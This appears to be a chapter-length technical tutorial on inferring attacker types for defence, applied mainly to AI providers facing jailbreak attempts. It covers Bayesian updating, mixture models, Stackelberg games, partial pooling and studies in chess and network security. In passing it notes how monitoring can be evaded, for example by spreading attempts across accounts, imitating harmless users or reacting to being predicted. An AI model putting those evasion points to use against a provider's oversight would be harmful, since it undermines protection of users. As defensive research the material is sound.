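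An attacker's aim determines how much harm a successful attack would do. A provider can usually estimate the aim from the subject of the requests, although people may disguise what they want or ask about harmless subjects while testing a method. The provider should measure skill relative to the difficulty of the request and the model that received it. Persistence depends partly on the defence, so the provider should record why each series of attempts ended and shouldn't treat a banned attacker's total as the number of attempts they were willing to make.

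A provider can use attackers' reactions to refusal to predict what they are likely to do next. Each type can have its own set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of stopping after a refusal, 25% of rewording the request and 5% of starting again in a new conversation. A cluster that only summarises past behaviour becomes a type once it has a probability for each possible next action.

Clustering methods that measure the distance between records also depend on the units. Persistent attackers and experts in the invented population differ by 80 attempts and by 0.09 in success rate. If the defender uses these numbers as they are, the clusters will depend almost entirely on the number of attempts. Putting the features on comparable scales avoids this, but the defender still has to judge which differences matter when choosing the scales.

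### Why technique is a poor guide to type

Grouping attackers by jailbreak technique is convenient because the text of a prompt is easy to classify. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts the conversations from a red-teaming challenge into seven families of technique. Impersonation and fictional scenarios appeared in 696 conversations (51%). Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2% for a family labelled "data poisoning".

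These figures are useful to someone designing a filter, but they describe techniques rather than the people who use them. Suppose an expert spends a week writing a prompt and posts it on a forum, where 50 casual users copy it. Grouping by technique puts all 51 people together, although only the expert could write a replacement if the provider blocked the prompt. If the expert also uses two other techniques, they appear in three groups. A technique's success rate also depends on who uses it, so it can fall after a prompt becomes public simply because less skilled people have started using it.

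Similarly worded attacks sometimes come from the same person. In the 2026 prompt injection contest, four of the five groups of nearly identical attacks each came from one person. But the contestants were competing for prizes, so they had a reason to keep good prompts secret, unlike people who post on forums. How a person changes techniques is a safer feature than which technique they use. For example, after a refusal they might invent a variation or paste in another ready-made prompt.

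### Rare but dangerous attackers

The experts in the invented population are rare but easy to find, because each of them makes 100 attempts. Dangerous attackers who try only a few times are much harder to detect. Suppose 990 people have a success rate of 1% and ten have a rate of 10%, and everyone makes five attempts. A model with a single success rate of 1.09% fits the counts almost perfectly. Adding the second type, even with the right share and success rate, raises ln L by only about 0.24 on average. The Bayesian information criterion requires an increase of 6.9, so a defender using it would almost always group the ten with everyone else. The defender would need records of more than 40,000 attackers before the criterion typically favoured two types.

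If each success by the ten does 100 times as much damage as anyone else's, they cause about 91% of the harm, but the likelihood does not account for damage. Small improvements in predicting ordinary attackers add up in the likelihood because there are so many of them. If the defender limits the number of types, the fitted types may therefore all describe minor differences within the majority.

One remedy is to reserve a type for these attackers. An expert sets the type's success rate, perhaps from red-team results, and its share of the population, perhaps 1%. The defender then runs the expectation-maximisation algorithm as usual but keeps those two values fixed. The defender can't do much to correct the expert's estimate of the share from the records, so they should repeat the analysis with a range of shares, as Sengupta and colleagues did, and see whether the best response changes.

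Another remedy is to weight the records by harm, multiplying each attacker's contribution to ln L by the damage they could do. If the ten dangerous attackers are recognisable from their aims and have a weight of 100, they influence the fit as much as 1,000 ordinary ones. But the fitted shares then no longer describe the population, because the ten appear to make up about half of it instead of 1%. Weighting also adds no information, and it treats one person's lucky success as if 100 people had succeeded. Zhang and Martinez tried a related method, giving extra weight to records with known labels, and found that it didn't improve accuracy. When the aim is already visible, it is simpler to model these attackers separately and account for the greater harm when choosing a response.

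The defender can also choose a plan that doesn't depend on the shares. Kar describes a method called Robust SUQR, which picks the plan x that solves

max_x min_ω Σ_t U_t(x) q_t(ω | x),

where U_t(x) is the defender's expected result if target t is attacked and q_t(ω | x) is the probability that an attacker with weights ω chooses it. For every plan, the defender finds the attacker on the list who would do the most damage, and then picks the plan that limits this damage most. A type with a 0.1% share has as much influence as one with a 90% share. However, the list contains a set of weights estimated from each recorded attack, and one bad estimate could determine the whole plan, so it is worth checking whether the plan changes when the defender removes the worst type from the list.

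## Inferring an attacker's type from what they do

In type-based inference, a defender starts with a list of attacker types, drawn from experts or past records. Each time a new attacker acts, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type, then predicts the attacker's next action and chooses a response.

### Updating after two attempts

In the invented population of 1,000 attackers, the prior for a new attacker is 90% casual, 9% persistent and 1% expert. Suppose the attacker's first attempt fails and the second succeeds. For each type, the likelihood of this record is the probability of a failure multiplied by the probability of a success. The defender multiplies each likelihood by that type's prior, then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.00269.

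| Type | Prior | Likelihood of the record | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90% | 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999 | 0.000899 | 33.4% |
| Persistent | 9% | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.000891 | 33.1% |
| Expert | 1% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.000900 | 33.5% |

Each type now has a probability of about one third. Casual attackers are 90 times as common as experts, but an expert is about 90 times as likely to leave this record, so the two differences cancel out.

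The defender estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed by averaging the three types' success rates, weighted by the posterior. The result is about 3.7%, up from 0.28% before the first attempt. No type has a success rate near 3.7%. Most of the figure comes from the one-third chance that the attacker is an expert.

A success is much stronger evidence of an attacker's type than a failure. Each success multiplies by 100 the odds that the attacker is an expert rather than a casual attacker, while each failure multiplies those odds by 0.9. It takes about 44 failures to cancel out one success.

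The calculation assumes that attempts are independent once the attacker's type is known, so the defender should count repeats of one working prompt as a single success. If a casual user sent a published prompt twice and it worked both times, counting two successes would give a 91% probability that the user is an expert.

### What a third attempt reveals

A third attempt changes the probabilities before anyone knows whether it succeeded. Casual attackers in the invented population make exactly two attempts, so a third has zero likelihood for that type and rules it out. The attacker with one success in two attempts is now equally likely to be persistent or an expert, and the predicted chance that the third attempt succeeds rises from 3.7% to 5.5%.

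Persistence is evidence of expertise even if no attempt has succeeded. If an attacker fails twice and tries again, the probability that they are an expert rises from 1% to about 8%.

Zero probabilities are dangerous because no later evidence can reverse them. Suppose an attacker fails 20 times in a row. Based on the failures, there is less than a 2% chance that this is an expert. But persistent attackers are defined to stop after 20 attempts, so a 21st attempt raises the probability of an expert to 100%, even though a persistent attacker who tried once more than usual would be a far better explanation. A 101st attempt has zero probability under every type, so updating the probabilities would require dividing zero by zero.

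The solution is to give each type a range of possible behaviour. For example, casual attackers could have a 50% chance of stopping after each attempt, persistent attackers 5% and experts 1%, which keeps the average numbers of attempts at 2, 20 and 100. If an attacker fails 20 times and makes a 21st attempt, the probability that they are an expert is about 4% instead of 100%. If an attacker succeeds once in two attempts and starts a third, there is still a 12% probability that they are casual.

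*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) shows that the same failure can occur when a player changes type. In its example, a player switches at random between a type that always chooses action A and one that always chooses B. Once both actions have occurred, each type has a probability of zero and the posterior is undefined. Adding the probabilities of the player's actions instead of multiplying them solves this case, but it can give the wrong answer for a player who never switches. If a player always chooses A, and the alternative type chooses A half the time, the correct type's probability settles at only two thirds with adding, whereas multiplying would bring it ever closer to 100%.

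### Choosing a response

The defender should choose the response with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of the losses under each type, weighted by that type's posterior probability. This may not be the best response to the most likely type.

Under the original definitions, the attacker who has failed twice and is starting a third attempt is 92% likely to be persistent and 8% likely to be an expert. A persistent attacker has 18 attempts left and an expected 0.18 successes, while an expert has 98 attempts left and an expected 9.8 successes. In this example, the provider can do nothing, apply a stricter filter that prevents half of the successes, or carry out a full review that prevents all of them. Applying the filter is as undesirable as 0.2 successes, and carrying out the review is as undesirable as one.

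| Response | Loss if persistent | Loss if expert | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 9.8 | 0.99 |
| Stricter filter | 0.29 | 5.1 | 0.69 |
| Full review | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The best response to a persistent attacker is to do nothing, and the best response to an expert is a full review. But because the provider doesn't know which type it faces, its best choice is the stricter filter. At this point in the attack, doing nothing is best if the probability of an expert is below about 2%, and a full review is best if it is above about 15%. If one of the first two attempts had succeeded, the probability would be about 50%, and a full review would be best.

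The table also shows the value of finding out the attacker's type. A provider that knew the type would review experts and do nothing about persistent attackers, with an expected loss of 0.25. A reliable answer is therefore worth a little under half a success. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that include this value when comparing actions, so an action can be worth taking partly for what it reveals. They also note that a test may change the other agent's behaviour in unintended ways. For example, a warning message might show how determined someone is, but it might also prompt them to open a new account.

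### Committing to a plan in advance

So far, the provider has chosen a response to one attacker after seeing their record. Many defences, such as patrol schedules and published rules, instead apply to everyone, and attackers can study them before acting. A Bayesian Stackelberg game is a Stackelberg game in which the defender commits to a plan without knowing the attacker's type. Each type responds to the plan in the way that suits it best, so the defender picks the plan x that solves

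max_x Σ_k π_k U(x, a_k(x)),

where π_k is the probability of type k, a_k(x) is what that type does when it sees the plan, and U is the defender's payoff.

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. Sixty per cent of attackers value A at 3 and B at 1, and the other 40% value A at 1 and B at 3. A guarded target is worth nothing to any attacker. If the guard spends 74% of the time at A, the first type still attacks A, where it expects 3 × 0.26 = 0.78, compared with 0.74 at B. The second type attacks B, and 45% of all attacks succeed. If the guard spends 76% of the time at A, the first type switches to B, and 76% of attacks succeed. The defender has to calculate each type's reaction to every plan, because a small change in the plan can cause a large change in where people attack.

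The standard Bayesian Stackelberg game assumes the defender knows the probability of each type. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies how a defender who knows what each type wants can learn these probabilities over repeated games. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) analyses a method that narrows down the good plans in stages while estimating the probabilities. Each stage uses a shortlist of types, and any type left off it has a probability of at most three times the current margin of error.

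Ignoring a type raises the defender's expected loss by at most the type's probability multiplied by the damage it can do. For a rare type, this is small if all types do similar damage, but not if that type is far more dangerous than the rest.

### How quickly the posterior settles

In their survey, Albrecht and Stone explain that the method's main advantage is speed. If the list contains the attacker's true type, or one similar enough, the defender can often identify it after a few observations. Building a model from scratch would take many more.

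The number of observations needed to identify an attacker's type depends on how differently the types behave. Suppose a provider faces an expert and uses only successes and failures to distinguish experts from persistent attackers. Most attempts by either type fail, so it would take roughly 36 attempts on average to be 95% sure. Now suppose experts respond to 80% of refusals by writing a new variation, while persistent attackers do so 20% of the time. Each new variation multiplies the odds that the attacker is an expert by four, and about six refusals would be enough.

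Albrecht and colleagues also extend a result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer to show that the predictions eventually become correct under three conditions: the player's type doesn't change, the true type is on the list, and every type on the list has a prior above zero. The result puts no limit on how long this will take, and it doesn't guarantee that the modeller will ever know the true type.

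Their example of this has two types of player who cooperate as long as their opponent does. If the opponent stops cooperating, one type has a 10% chance of never cooperating again and the other has a 50% chance. Once a player has stopped cooperating for good, both types predict the same behaviour for the rest of the game. Those predictions are correct, but the player's later actions can't reveal its type.

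### When the true type is missing

Posterior probabilities always add up to 100%, so at least one type on the list will get a substantial probability under Bayes' rule even if none of them is right. Suppose an attacker's true success rate is 5%, between the 1% rate for persistent attackers and the 10% rate for experts, and the attacker succeeds 15 times in 300 attempts. If the provider infers the type from success rates alone, it will be more than 99% sure that the attacker is an expert and will predict a success rate of about 10%, twice the true rate.

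The error matters only if it leads the provider to choose a worse response. The provider predicts ten successes in the attacker's next 100 attempts, when the true expected number is five, but a full review is the best response in either case. Suppose instead that the true rate is 3% and the attacker succeeds nine times in 300 attempts. The provider will be almost certain that this is a persistent attacker and will expect only one success in the next 100 attempts. It will therefore choose the stricter filter, which has a true expected loss of 1.7, compared with 1 for a full review.

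The posterior can't reveal this mistake, because it only compares the types with each other. The provider also needs to check whether the favoured type fits the record on its own. An expert should succeed about 30 times in 300 attempts, and 15 successes is almost three standard deviations below that. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic test that checks, during the interaction, whether a hypothesised type could have produced the observed actions, and they report high accuracy in their experiments. When a type fails such a test, the defender can add a new type or use a more cautious response that doesn't depend on the list of types.

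### Types with adjustable parameters

Another way to avoid missing types is to make each type more flexible. For instance, a provider could let an expert's success rate be anything from 4% to 20% and estimate it separately for each attacker. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes a general method. The defender keeps an estimate of each type's parameters. After each action, it updates the estimates for one or more types, then uses the new values in Bayes' rule.

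With this method, an early, inaccurate estimate of the parameters could give an observed action zero probability under the true type, ruling that type out before the estimate improved. Albrecht and Stone prevent this by adding 0.01 to the probability of every action and rescaling.

They tested the method in a simulated game in which agents on a grid have to work together to collect items. One agent had to predict what the others would do. Each of the others was one of four types, two kinds of leader and two kinds of follower, and had three parameters for its skill and field of vision. The researchers ran 500 games on a small grid with one other agent and 500 on a larger grid with two.

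When the predicting agent knew the correct parameters for the true type, the team collected every item in time in 98% of the small games and 79% of the large ones. With fixed random parameters, the team did so in only 71% and 41%. The agent often acted on a wrong prediction and became stuck in a loop without discovering the error. All the methods of estimating the parameters improved on the random values.

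The results were worse for identifying types. The next table gives the average probability assigned to the true type at the end of the small games.

| How the agent set the parameters | Final probability of the true type |
|---|---|
| Correct values for the true type | 97.5% |
| Best estimation method, 50 values tested per update | 57.4% |
| Best estimation method, 10 values tested per update | 48.2% |
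| Approximate Bayesian updating | 40.1% |
| Random values | 31.4% |

A random guess among four types would be right 25% of the time. Under every method, the agent ended up on average more than 90% sure of one type, but that type was often wrong. A defender should therefore be careful about treating a 90% posterior as a 90% chance of being right when the parameters are also uncertain.

The best method was also slow, taking about a second per update when it tested ten values, compared with about 0.05 seconds for approximate Bayesian updating. Updating only one of the four types after each action cut computing time by about three quarters, with similar performance. These were cooperative games in a simple simulation, where the true type was always on the list and nobody was trying to mislead the agent, so inferring the types of real attackers is likely to be harder.

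### Attackers who look the same

Different types sometimes produce the same actions, and then no amount of computation can tell them apart. If two types are equally likely to take each observed action, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. Suppose 99 curious students and one person planning an attack all begin with the same ten questions about chemistry. After the tenth question, the chance that a given questioner is planning an attack is still 1%. An attacker may also imitate a harmless type on purpose.

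Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, study attacks in which someone alters the data that a simple prediction model receives in order to change its output. They describe an attacker by three things: what the attacker believes about the model, which changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker wants to achieve. For linear models, they prove that any observed attack is consistent with any choice of two of these, because some choice of the third always makes the attack optimal.

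Different types of attacker can submit the same loan application. For example, an applicant who exaggerates their income but gives their true age may believe that the model ignores age, may be unable to fake their age, or may want to affect only a part of the result that depends on income.

The SHERLOC method searches for an attacker who would have produced the observed attacks. Choi and colleagues distinguish reconstructing the attacks from recovering the true attacker. On one real dataset with a linear model, the method reproduced the attacks perfectly, but its estimate of what the attacker could change was much further from the truth than the initial guess. On artificial data with a linear model, the score for recovering the attacker's capabilities fell from a perfect 1 with two input variables to 0.07 with 16, even though the researchers gave the method extra information about those capabilities.

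More varied observations helped in some cases. The best attack on a linear model is often the same for every input, so seeing it again adds no information. With a polynomial model, the best attack depends on the input, and the method recovered the attackers' aims and capabilities almost perfectly in artificial data. It recovered capabilities much less accurately in real data. It also inferred the attackers' beliefs about the model poorly, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised the score for beliefs only from about 0.47 to 0.5.

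However, a defender may not need to identify the attacker exactly. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the attacker that SHERLOC had inferred, then compared the improvement with what they could have achieved by knowing the real attacker. They summarise the result as approximately 90–100% of that possible improvement. The individual figures were 89–100% when SHERLOC had to infer the attacker's beliefs and 72–105% when it had to infer the attacker's aims. In one case, the inferred attacker was hardly closer to the truth than the initial guess, but defending against it still gave 95–97% of the possible improvement.

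This is encouraging for defenders, but the tests did not include language models, and the researchers left out cases where even perfect knowledge of the attacker would have made little difference. They also assumed that the defender knew the general form of the attacker's decision and only had to estimate the values. Attackers who look the same under one defence may react differently to another. If the lender starts to verify incomes, the applicant who can't fake their age may give up, while the one who thought age was irrelevant may start lying about it. Changing the defence can therefore separate types that more data collected under the old defence could not.

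### Networks that learn from an attacker's history

A defender can also skip the list of types and train a neural network to predict an attacker's next action from their earlier ones. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential early example called ToMnet, which was trained on simulated agents moving around a grid. One part of the network turns an agent's behaviour in past games into a short list of numbers called an embedding. A second part, left out of the simplest experiments, does the same for the agent's actions so far in the current game. A third part uses the results to predict the agent's next action.

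The network learns its weights from many agents and uses the same weights for all of them. The weights therefore act as a prior that describes how agents in the training population usually behave. The embedding comes from one agent's behaviour and acts as a posterior for that agent.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this comparison on agents that each chose among five actions at random, with their own fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent strongly preferred a single action, while agents in another spread their choices much more evenly. After an agent has taken an action once, Bayes' rule gives about a 96% chance that its next action will be the same if it comes from the first population, and 25% if it comes from the second. The network's predictions closely matched the exact Bayesian answers for the population it had trained on. They were worse for agents from other populations,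 as happens when the prior is wrong. A network trained on a mixture of the two populations learned to tell which one an agent came from.

In a harder test, the agents were neural networks of three kinds. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 new ones. Without labels, it inferred each agent's kind and predicted the agent's movements accordingly. After the researchers limited how much information the embedding could hold, ToMnet also separated the agents without memory into two previously unknown groups, one that followed walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left.

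A network like this, trained on enough records from the invented population, should learn to predict a success rate of about 0.28% for a new attacker and, judging only by successes and failures, about 3.7% for one who has succeeded once in two attempts. A mixture model makes the same predictions with Bayes' rule. The network is a single model that uses the same weights for both attackers, but its predictions differ because their histories differ. A pooled model would give everyone in the population the same 2.6% success rate.

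The network doesn't require anyone to describe the types in advance, but it needs many attackers to learn from, and a provider with the invented population's records would have only ten experts. An embedding also has no name, which makes it harder for a person to check the model's reasoning or estimate the loss from each kind of attacker.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) applies the idea to defending a computer network. Its realistic test network has eight machines, simulated users and two scripted attackers. The "avoidant" attacker leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the "enticed" attacker ignores such signs if the target looks valuable. The right response to the same alerts therefore depends on the attacker's type. A decoy may be enough to drive away the first attacker, but the defender may have to cut off a machine to stop the second, which also disconnects the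 machine's legitimate users.

FOE-Dreamer encodes a window of recent alerts and its own actions as an embedding of the attacker. It is trained to predict the attacker's next action and target, without labels showing which of the two attackers it is facing. The embeddings of the two attackers still form clearly separate groups. After training, the model needs only the information a defender can normally see.

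The researchers measured the loss over episodes of about eight minutes, counting both the attacker's progress and the disruption to users. They trained each system for three days, with five training runs.

| Defender | Loss against the avoidant attacker | Loss against the enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Without separate tracking of user activity | 62 | 48 |
| Without that or the attacker embedding | 78 | 58 |
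| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| Fixed rules based on expert practice | 138 | 88 |
| No defence | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer's losses were about half of Rainbow's, but the embedding accounts for only part of the difference. Removing it added 16 points to the loss against the avoidant attacker and 10 against the enticed one. Chance could explain differences of this size, because each version was run only five times, with standard deviations of 11 to 16 points between runs. Du and Kiekintveld had also already removed the separate tracking of user activity when they removed the embedding, so they didn't measure what the embedding contributes to the full system. With both components removed, the system still did better than Rainbow, probably because it learns a model of the network and can train inside it.

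Uncertainty about the attacker also caused mistakes. Early in some episodes, while the embedding was still changing, the system repeatedly cut off machines and restored them, which disrupted users for no benefit. Du and Kiekintveld tested the system only against the two attackers it had trained on. It would still assign an embedding to a third kind of attacker and act on that embedding, so a defender using such a network needs a separate check for behaviour the network predicts badly.

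## Choosing between a pooled model, types and individual models

A defender who has watched one attacker for long enough can fit a model to that person's record alone. This takes more data and more work than assigning the attacker to a type, and for most attackers it gives worse predictions.

### When an individual model is worth its cost

An individual model is useful only if the attacker returns, because it can improve predictions only of later attempts. In the invented population of 1,000 attackers, a model fitted to a casual attacker's first attempt could help predict only one more, which has a 0.1% chance of success. A model fitted to an expert's first 50 attempts could help predict another 50, about five of which would succeed.

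The defender also needs to know which attempts the attacker made. If an expert spreads attempts over 20 unconnected accounts, each account's record is too short to fit a useful model.

For an individual model to be useful, attackers of the same type must also differ enough from each other. Suppose the success rates within a type have mean m and standard deviation s. An estimate from one attacker's record becomes more accurate, on average, than m after m(1 − m)/s² − 1 attempts. For a type with a mean of 10%, this is 35 attempts if s is five percentage points and 224 if s is two. All the experts in the invented population have the same success rate, so once the defender knows that an attacker is an expert, an individual estimate can only add noise.

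Finally, the extra knowledge has to change what the defender does. Basak, Černý and colleagues, in *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*, describe an experiment in which it mostly didn't. They recruited 155 people to play attackers in a game where two sides compete for control of six computers over five rounds. They divided the players into three groups by either their behaviour in the game or their scores on a questionnaire about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The groups were clearly different, with fitted values of λ ranging from 0.006 to 0.23 when players were grouped by behaviour. But defences planned with a separate model for each group were not significantly better than a defence planned with one model for everyone, even if the defender knew which group it was facing. Basak and colleagues think a one-parameter model was too simple to capture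 the differences that mattered.

The table applies these conditions to different kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the defender has | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt by a new attacker | Records of other attackers | Mixture model, or a pooled model if everyone will get the same response |
| Repeat attacker, short record | A few linked attempts | Types or partial pooling |
| Repeat attacker, long record, where attackers of the same type differ and the best response depends on the difference | Many linked attempts | Individual model that starts from the type's average |
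| Repeat attacker, long record, where attackers of the same type are alike or would all get the same response | Many linked attempts | Types |
| Attack that nobody can attribute | Its time, target and method | Pooled model that uses these details |

In the invented population, the right success rate for a new attacker's first attempt is the per-person average of 0.28%. The pooled rate of 2.6% is right for an attempt that could have come from anyone at any stage.

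### Partial pooling

Partial pooling combines an attacker's own record with the population's. Suppose an attacker has succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, a rate of 30%, while the population average is 1%. Ten attempts are too few to rely on. The population average is based on plenty of data, but it doesn't take this attacker's record into account.

If success rates in the population follow a Beta distribution, the estimate is a weighted average of the two:

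w × (attacker's own rate) + (1 − w) × (population average), where w = n/(n + α + β)

and n is the attacker's number of attempts. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the population counts for as much as 100 attempts with one success. Adding the attacker's ten attempts and three successes gives 4/110, or 3.6%. The attacker's own record has a weight of only 9%, which would rise to 50% after 100 attempts and 91% after 1,000.

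Using the invented population's three types gives a very different answer. Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability that the attacker is an expert, and the predicted success rate is about 9.8%.

The priors give different estimates because they imply very different numbers of highly skilled attackers. Under Beta(1, 99), only about one attacker in 34,000 has a success rate of 10% or more, so three early successes are much more likely to be a lucky run by somebody with a lower rate. In the invented population, one attacker in 100 has a rate of 10%, and such an attacker is by far the most likely source of this record. The population average matters much less, since the invented population has the lower average (0.28%, compared with 1%) but gives the higher estimate for this attacker. A Beta distribution with the same average and variance as the three types has the weight of only about 26 attempts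 and gives an estimate of 8.5%, close to the one from the types.

The attacker's record can't show which prior is right. If everyone made ten attempts, the probability of exactly three successes would be 0.053% under Beta(1, 99) and 0.058% under the three types. The defender has to choose between the priors by checking how well each predicts other attackers' records, especially long ones.

The two priors also behave differently as a record grows.

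| Successes and attempts | Own record | Beta(1, 99) | Three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

The estimate moves slowly with the Beta prior but eventually approaches the attacker's true rate. With three fixed types, it moves quickly but stops at 10% because no type has a higher rate. If the types have adjustable success rates, the estimate moves quickly and still eventually approaches the true rate.

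Whether the choice of prior matters depends on how much longer the attacker will continue. Suppose the provider again chooses between doing nothing, the stricter filter (which it counts as being as bad as 0.2 successful attempts) and a full review (as bad as one). If the attacker will make ten more attempts, the Beta prior predicts 0.36 successes and doing nothing is narrowly best, while the types predict 0.98 and the filter is best. With 90 more attempts, the predictions are 3.3 and 8.9, and a full review is best under both priors.

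### Cognitive models adjusted to each attacker

Success rates measure how skilled an attacker is, but a defender may also want to predict which attack someone will try next. Veksler and Buchler (2016), in *Know Your Enemy*, simulated this with a cognitive model, a program that imitates how people learn and decide. In their game, the attacker and the defender each choose one of four options in each of 200 rounds. Their two choices determine the attack's chance of success, which ranges from 10% to 90%. A defender who follows standard game theory picks options at random, in proportions that give every attack a 50% chance of success, and prevents 100 of the 200 attacks on average.

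The simulated attackers learn from experience. After using an option, an attacker changes its value, U, by

η(R − U),

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and η is the learning rate, which sets how much each result counts. If η is 0.2, a first success raises an option's value from 0 to 0.2, and a failure on the next attempt lowers it to −0.04. The attacker usually picks the option with the highest value, but random noise sometimes leads to another choice.

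In model tracing, the defender runs a copy of this model for each attacker and updates it with that attacker's actual choices and results. The defender then prepares for the option with the highest value in the copy. In the first simulation, the defender knew the learning rate and prevented between 121.5 and 153.6 attacks on average, depending on how noisy the attacker's choices were.

The second simulation gave attackers prior preferences that the defender didn't know about. Mild preferences made almost no difference, because the results of a few games soon outweighed them. Strong ones caused more trouble, because an attacker might never try an option it disliked, and its value in the defender's copy would stay too high. Veksler and Buchler solved this by lowering that value each time the attacker passed over the option. The defender then did almost as well as against attackers without preferences.

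In the third simulation, the defender estimated each attacker's learning rate by comparing four possible values and using the one that had best predicted that attacker's choices so far. Averaged over the 12 kinds of attacker in the results, this prevented 135.9 attacks. Using a learning rate of 0.3 for every attacker prevented 136.2 and was slightly better against 11 of the 12 kinds. Shared rates of 0.2 and 0.4 did about as well as individual adjustment, and only 0.1 was clearly worse, at 129.5.

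Almost all of the benefit therefore came from keeping track of each attacker's history. Fitting a separate parameter to each attacker only added protection against a bad choice of the shared value. These results are a best case because the simulated attackers followed the same learning rule as the defender's model.

Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, tested the method on 160 people, who each played 50 games as the attacker and earned five cents per win. A defender choosing at random would pick the best response 25% of the time. Model tracing beat that rate by about seven percentage points, and by about five when it used parameters fitted to each participant.

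These gains are much smaller than in the simulations, apparently because people noticed that the defender was predicting them and changed their behaviour. One participant avoided the predicted option 20 times in a row, which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. In a second experiment, the defender hid its ability to predict for the first 30 games by playing either one fixed option or a random mix. When it switched to individual predictions, it did significantly better than a defender that had used them from the start. However, playing a fixed option makes the defence worse than random until the switch, so this approach makes sense only if the later attacks matter much more than the early ones.

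Other researchers want to predict more than the next choice. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) proposes estimating an attacker's cognitive biases from activity logs. A defender could then predict how that attacker would react to a particular deception.

### Individual models of chess players

The most detailed evidence on modelling individuals comes from online chess, where some people have played tens of thousands of recorded games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict the moves of players at different skill levels. They then took one of these networks and, for each of 400 people, trained a separate copy further on that person's games.

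The next table compares these individual models with the Maia network for the player's level. It gives the percentage of moves each predicted correctly, leaving out the first five moves by each side.

| Games by the player | Model for the player's level | Individual model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

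The individual models were four to five points more accurate on average, but they needed about 5,000 games to show a clear improvement. With 1,000 games they did worse than the shared model, probably because they overfitted the small sample.

Later work needed far fewer games because it shared most of the model across players. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained one network on 47,864 players and gave each player a list of 256 numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. This raised accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. In a comparison with separately trained models, the shared network came within one percentage point of their accuracy and used about 1% of the computing per player.

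*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games. Its method, Maia4All, learns from a set of "prototype" players with long records. It then finds the prototypes who play most like the new person, starts from a weighted average of their descriptions, and adjusts that average to fit the new person's games. With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% for the shared model to 53.2%. Adjusting the shared model's descriptions directly, without using prototypes, raised accuracy to only 51.9%.

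One comparison illustrates partial pooling. With 20 games, adjusting only the new player's description gave 53.2%, while adjusting the whole network gave 53.0%. With 500 games, adjusting the description gave 53.7% and adjusting the whole network gave 54.0%. The differences are small, but they fit the rule that as an individual's record grows, it should determine more of the model.

The gains may look small because accuracy scores only the move the model ranks as most likely. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises this measure for ignoring how people's decisions naturally vary. A defender would usually care more about whether a model gives the right probability to each possible action, including unlikely but dangerous ones.

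### Differences between chess players and attackers

Twenty chess games contain about 800 positions in which the player had to choose a move, and the 5,000 games that the first individual models needed contain about 200,000. An expert in the invented population makes 100 attempts, which is roughly as many decisions as in two and a half games. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a jailbreak attempt may include several paragraphs of the attacker's own writing and so can contain more information than a chess move. Even so, few attackers will leave enough data for a model trained mainly on their own behaviour.

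Chess players also have little reason to hide their identity. The site in these studies encourages people to keep a single account, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues selected players whose accounts were more than a year old and whose ratings had been fairly stable. But an attacker may abandon an account after every refusal, share one with other people or paste in text that somebody else wrote. Because the selected players had fairly stable ratings, the results also don't show how well an individual model would follow someone who was improving quickly.

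A chess player loses nothing if a research model predicts their moves. An attacker whom a defender predicts correctly will fail more often and so has a reason to change their behaviour, as the people in the security game did. The rules of chess also stay the same, whereas a provider may change its filters while it is still collecting the attacker's record.

The more transferable result is that starting from similar people helps. A provider could find past attackers who resemble a new one, begin with their average behaviour, and adjust the prediction gradually as the new attacker's record grows. This requires a varied set of past attackers. In Tang and colleagues' tests, choosing prototypes from only part of the skill range made predictions worse, and a provider with ten known experts might not have enough variety.

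### Training one defender against several types

A defender who can't identify attackers may do better with a single defence that works reasonably well against all of them. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) tested this in simulated networks of 50 computers. The simulations used two types of attacker, which could take the same actions but had different goals. The goal of the first, modelled on ransomware gangs, was to control at least 80% of the network. The goal of the second, modelled on spies, was to get data from one valuable computer. The defender detected 60% of the attacker's activity and mistook 10% of harmless activity for an attack.

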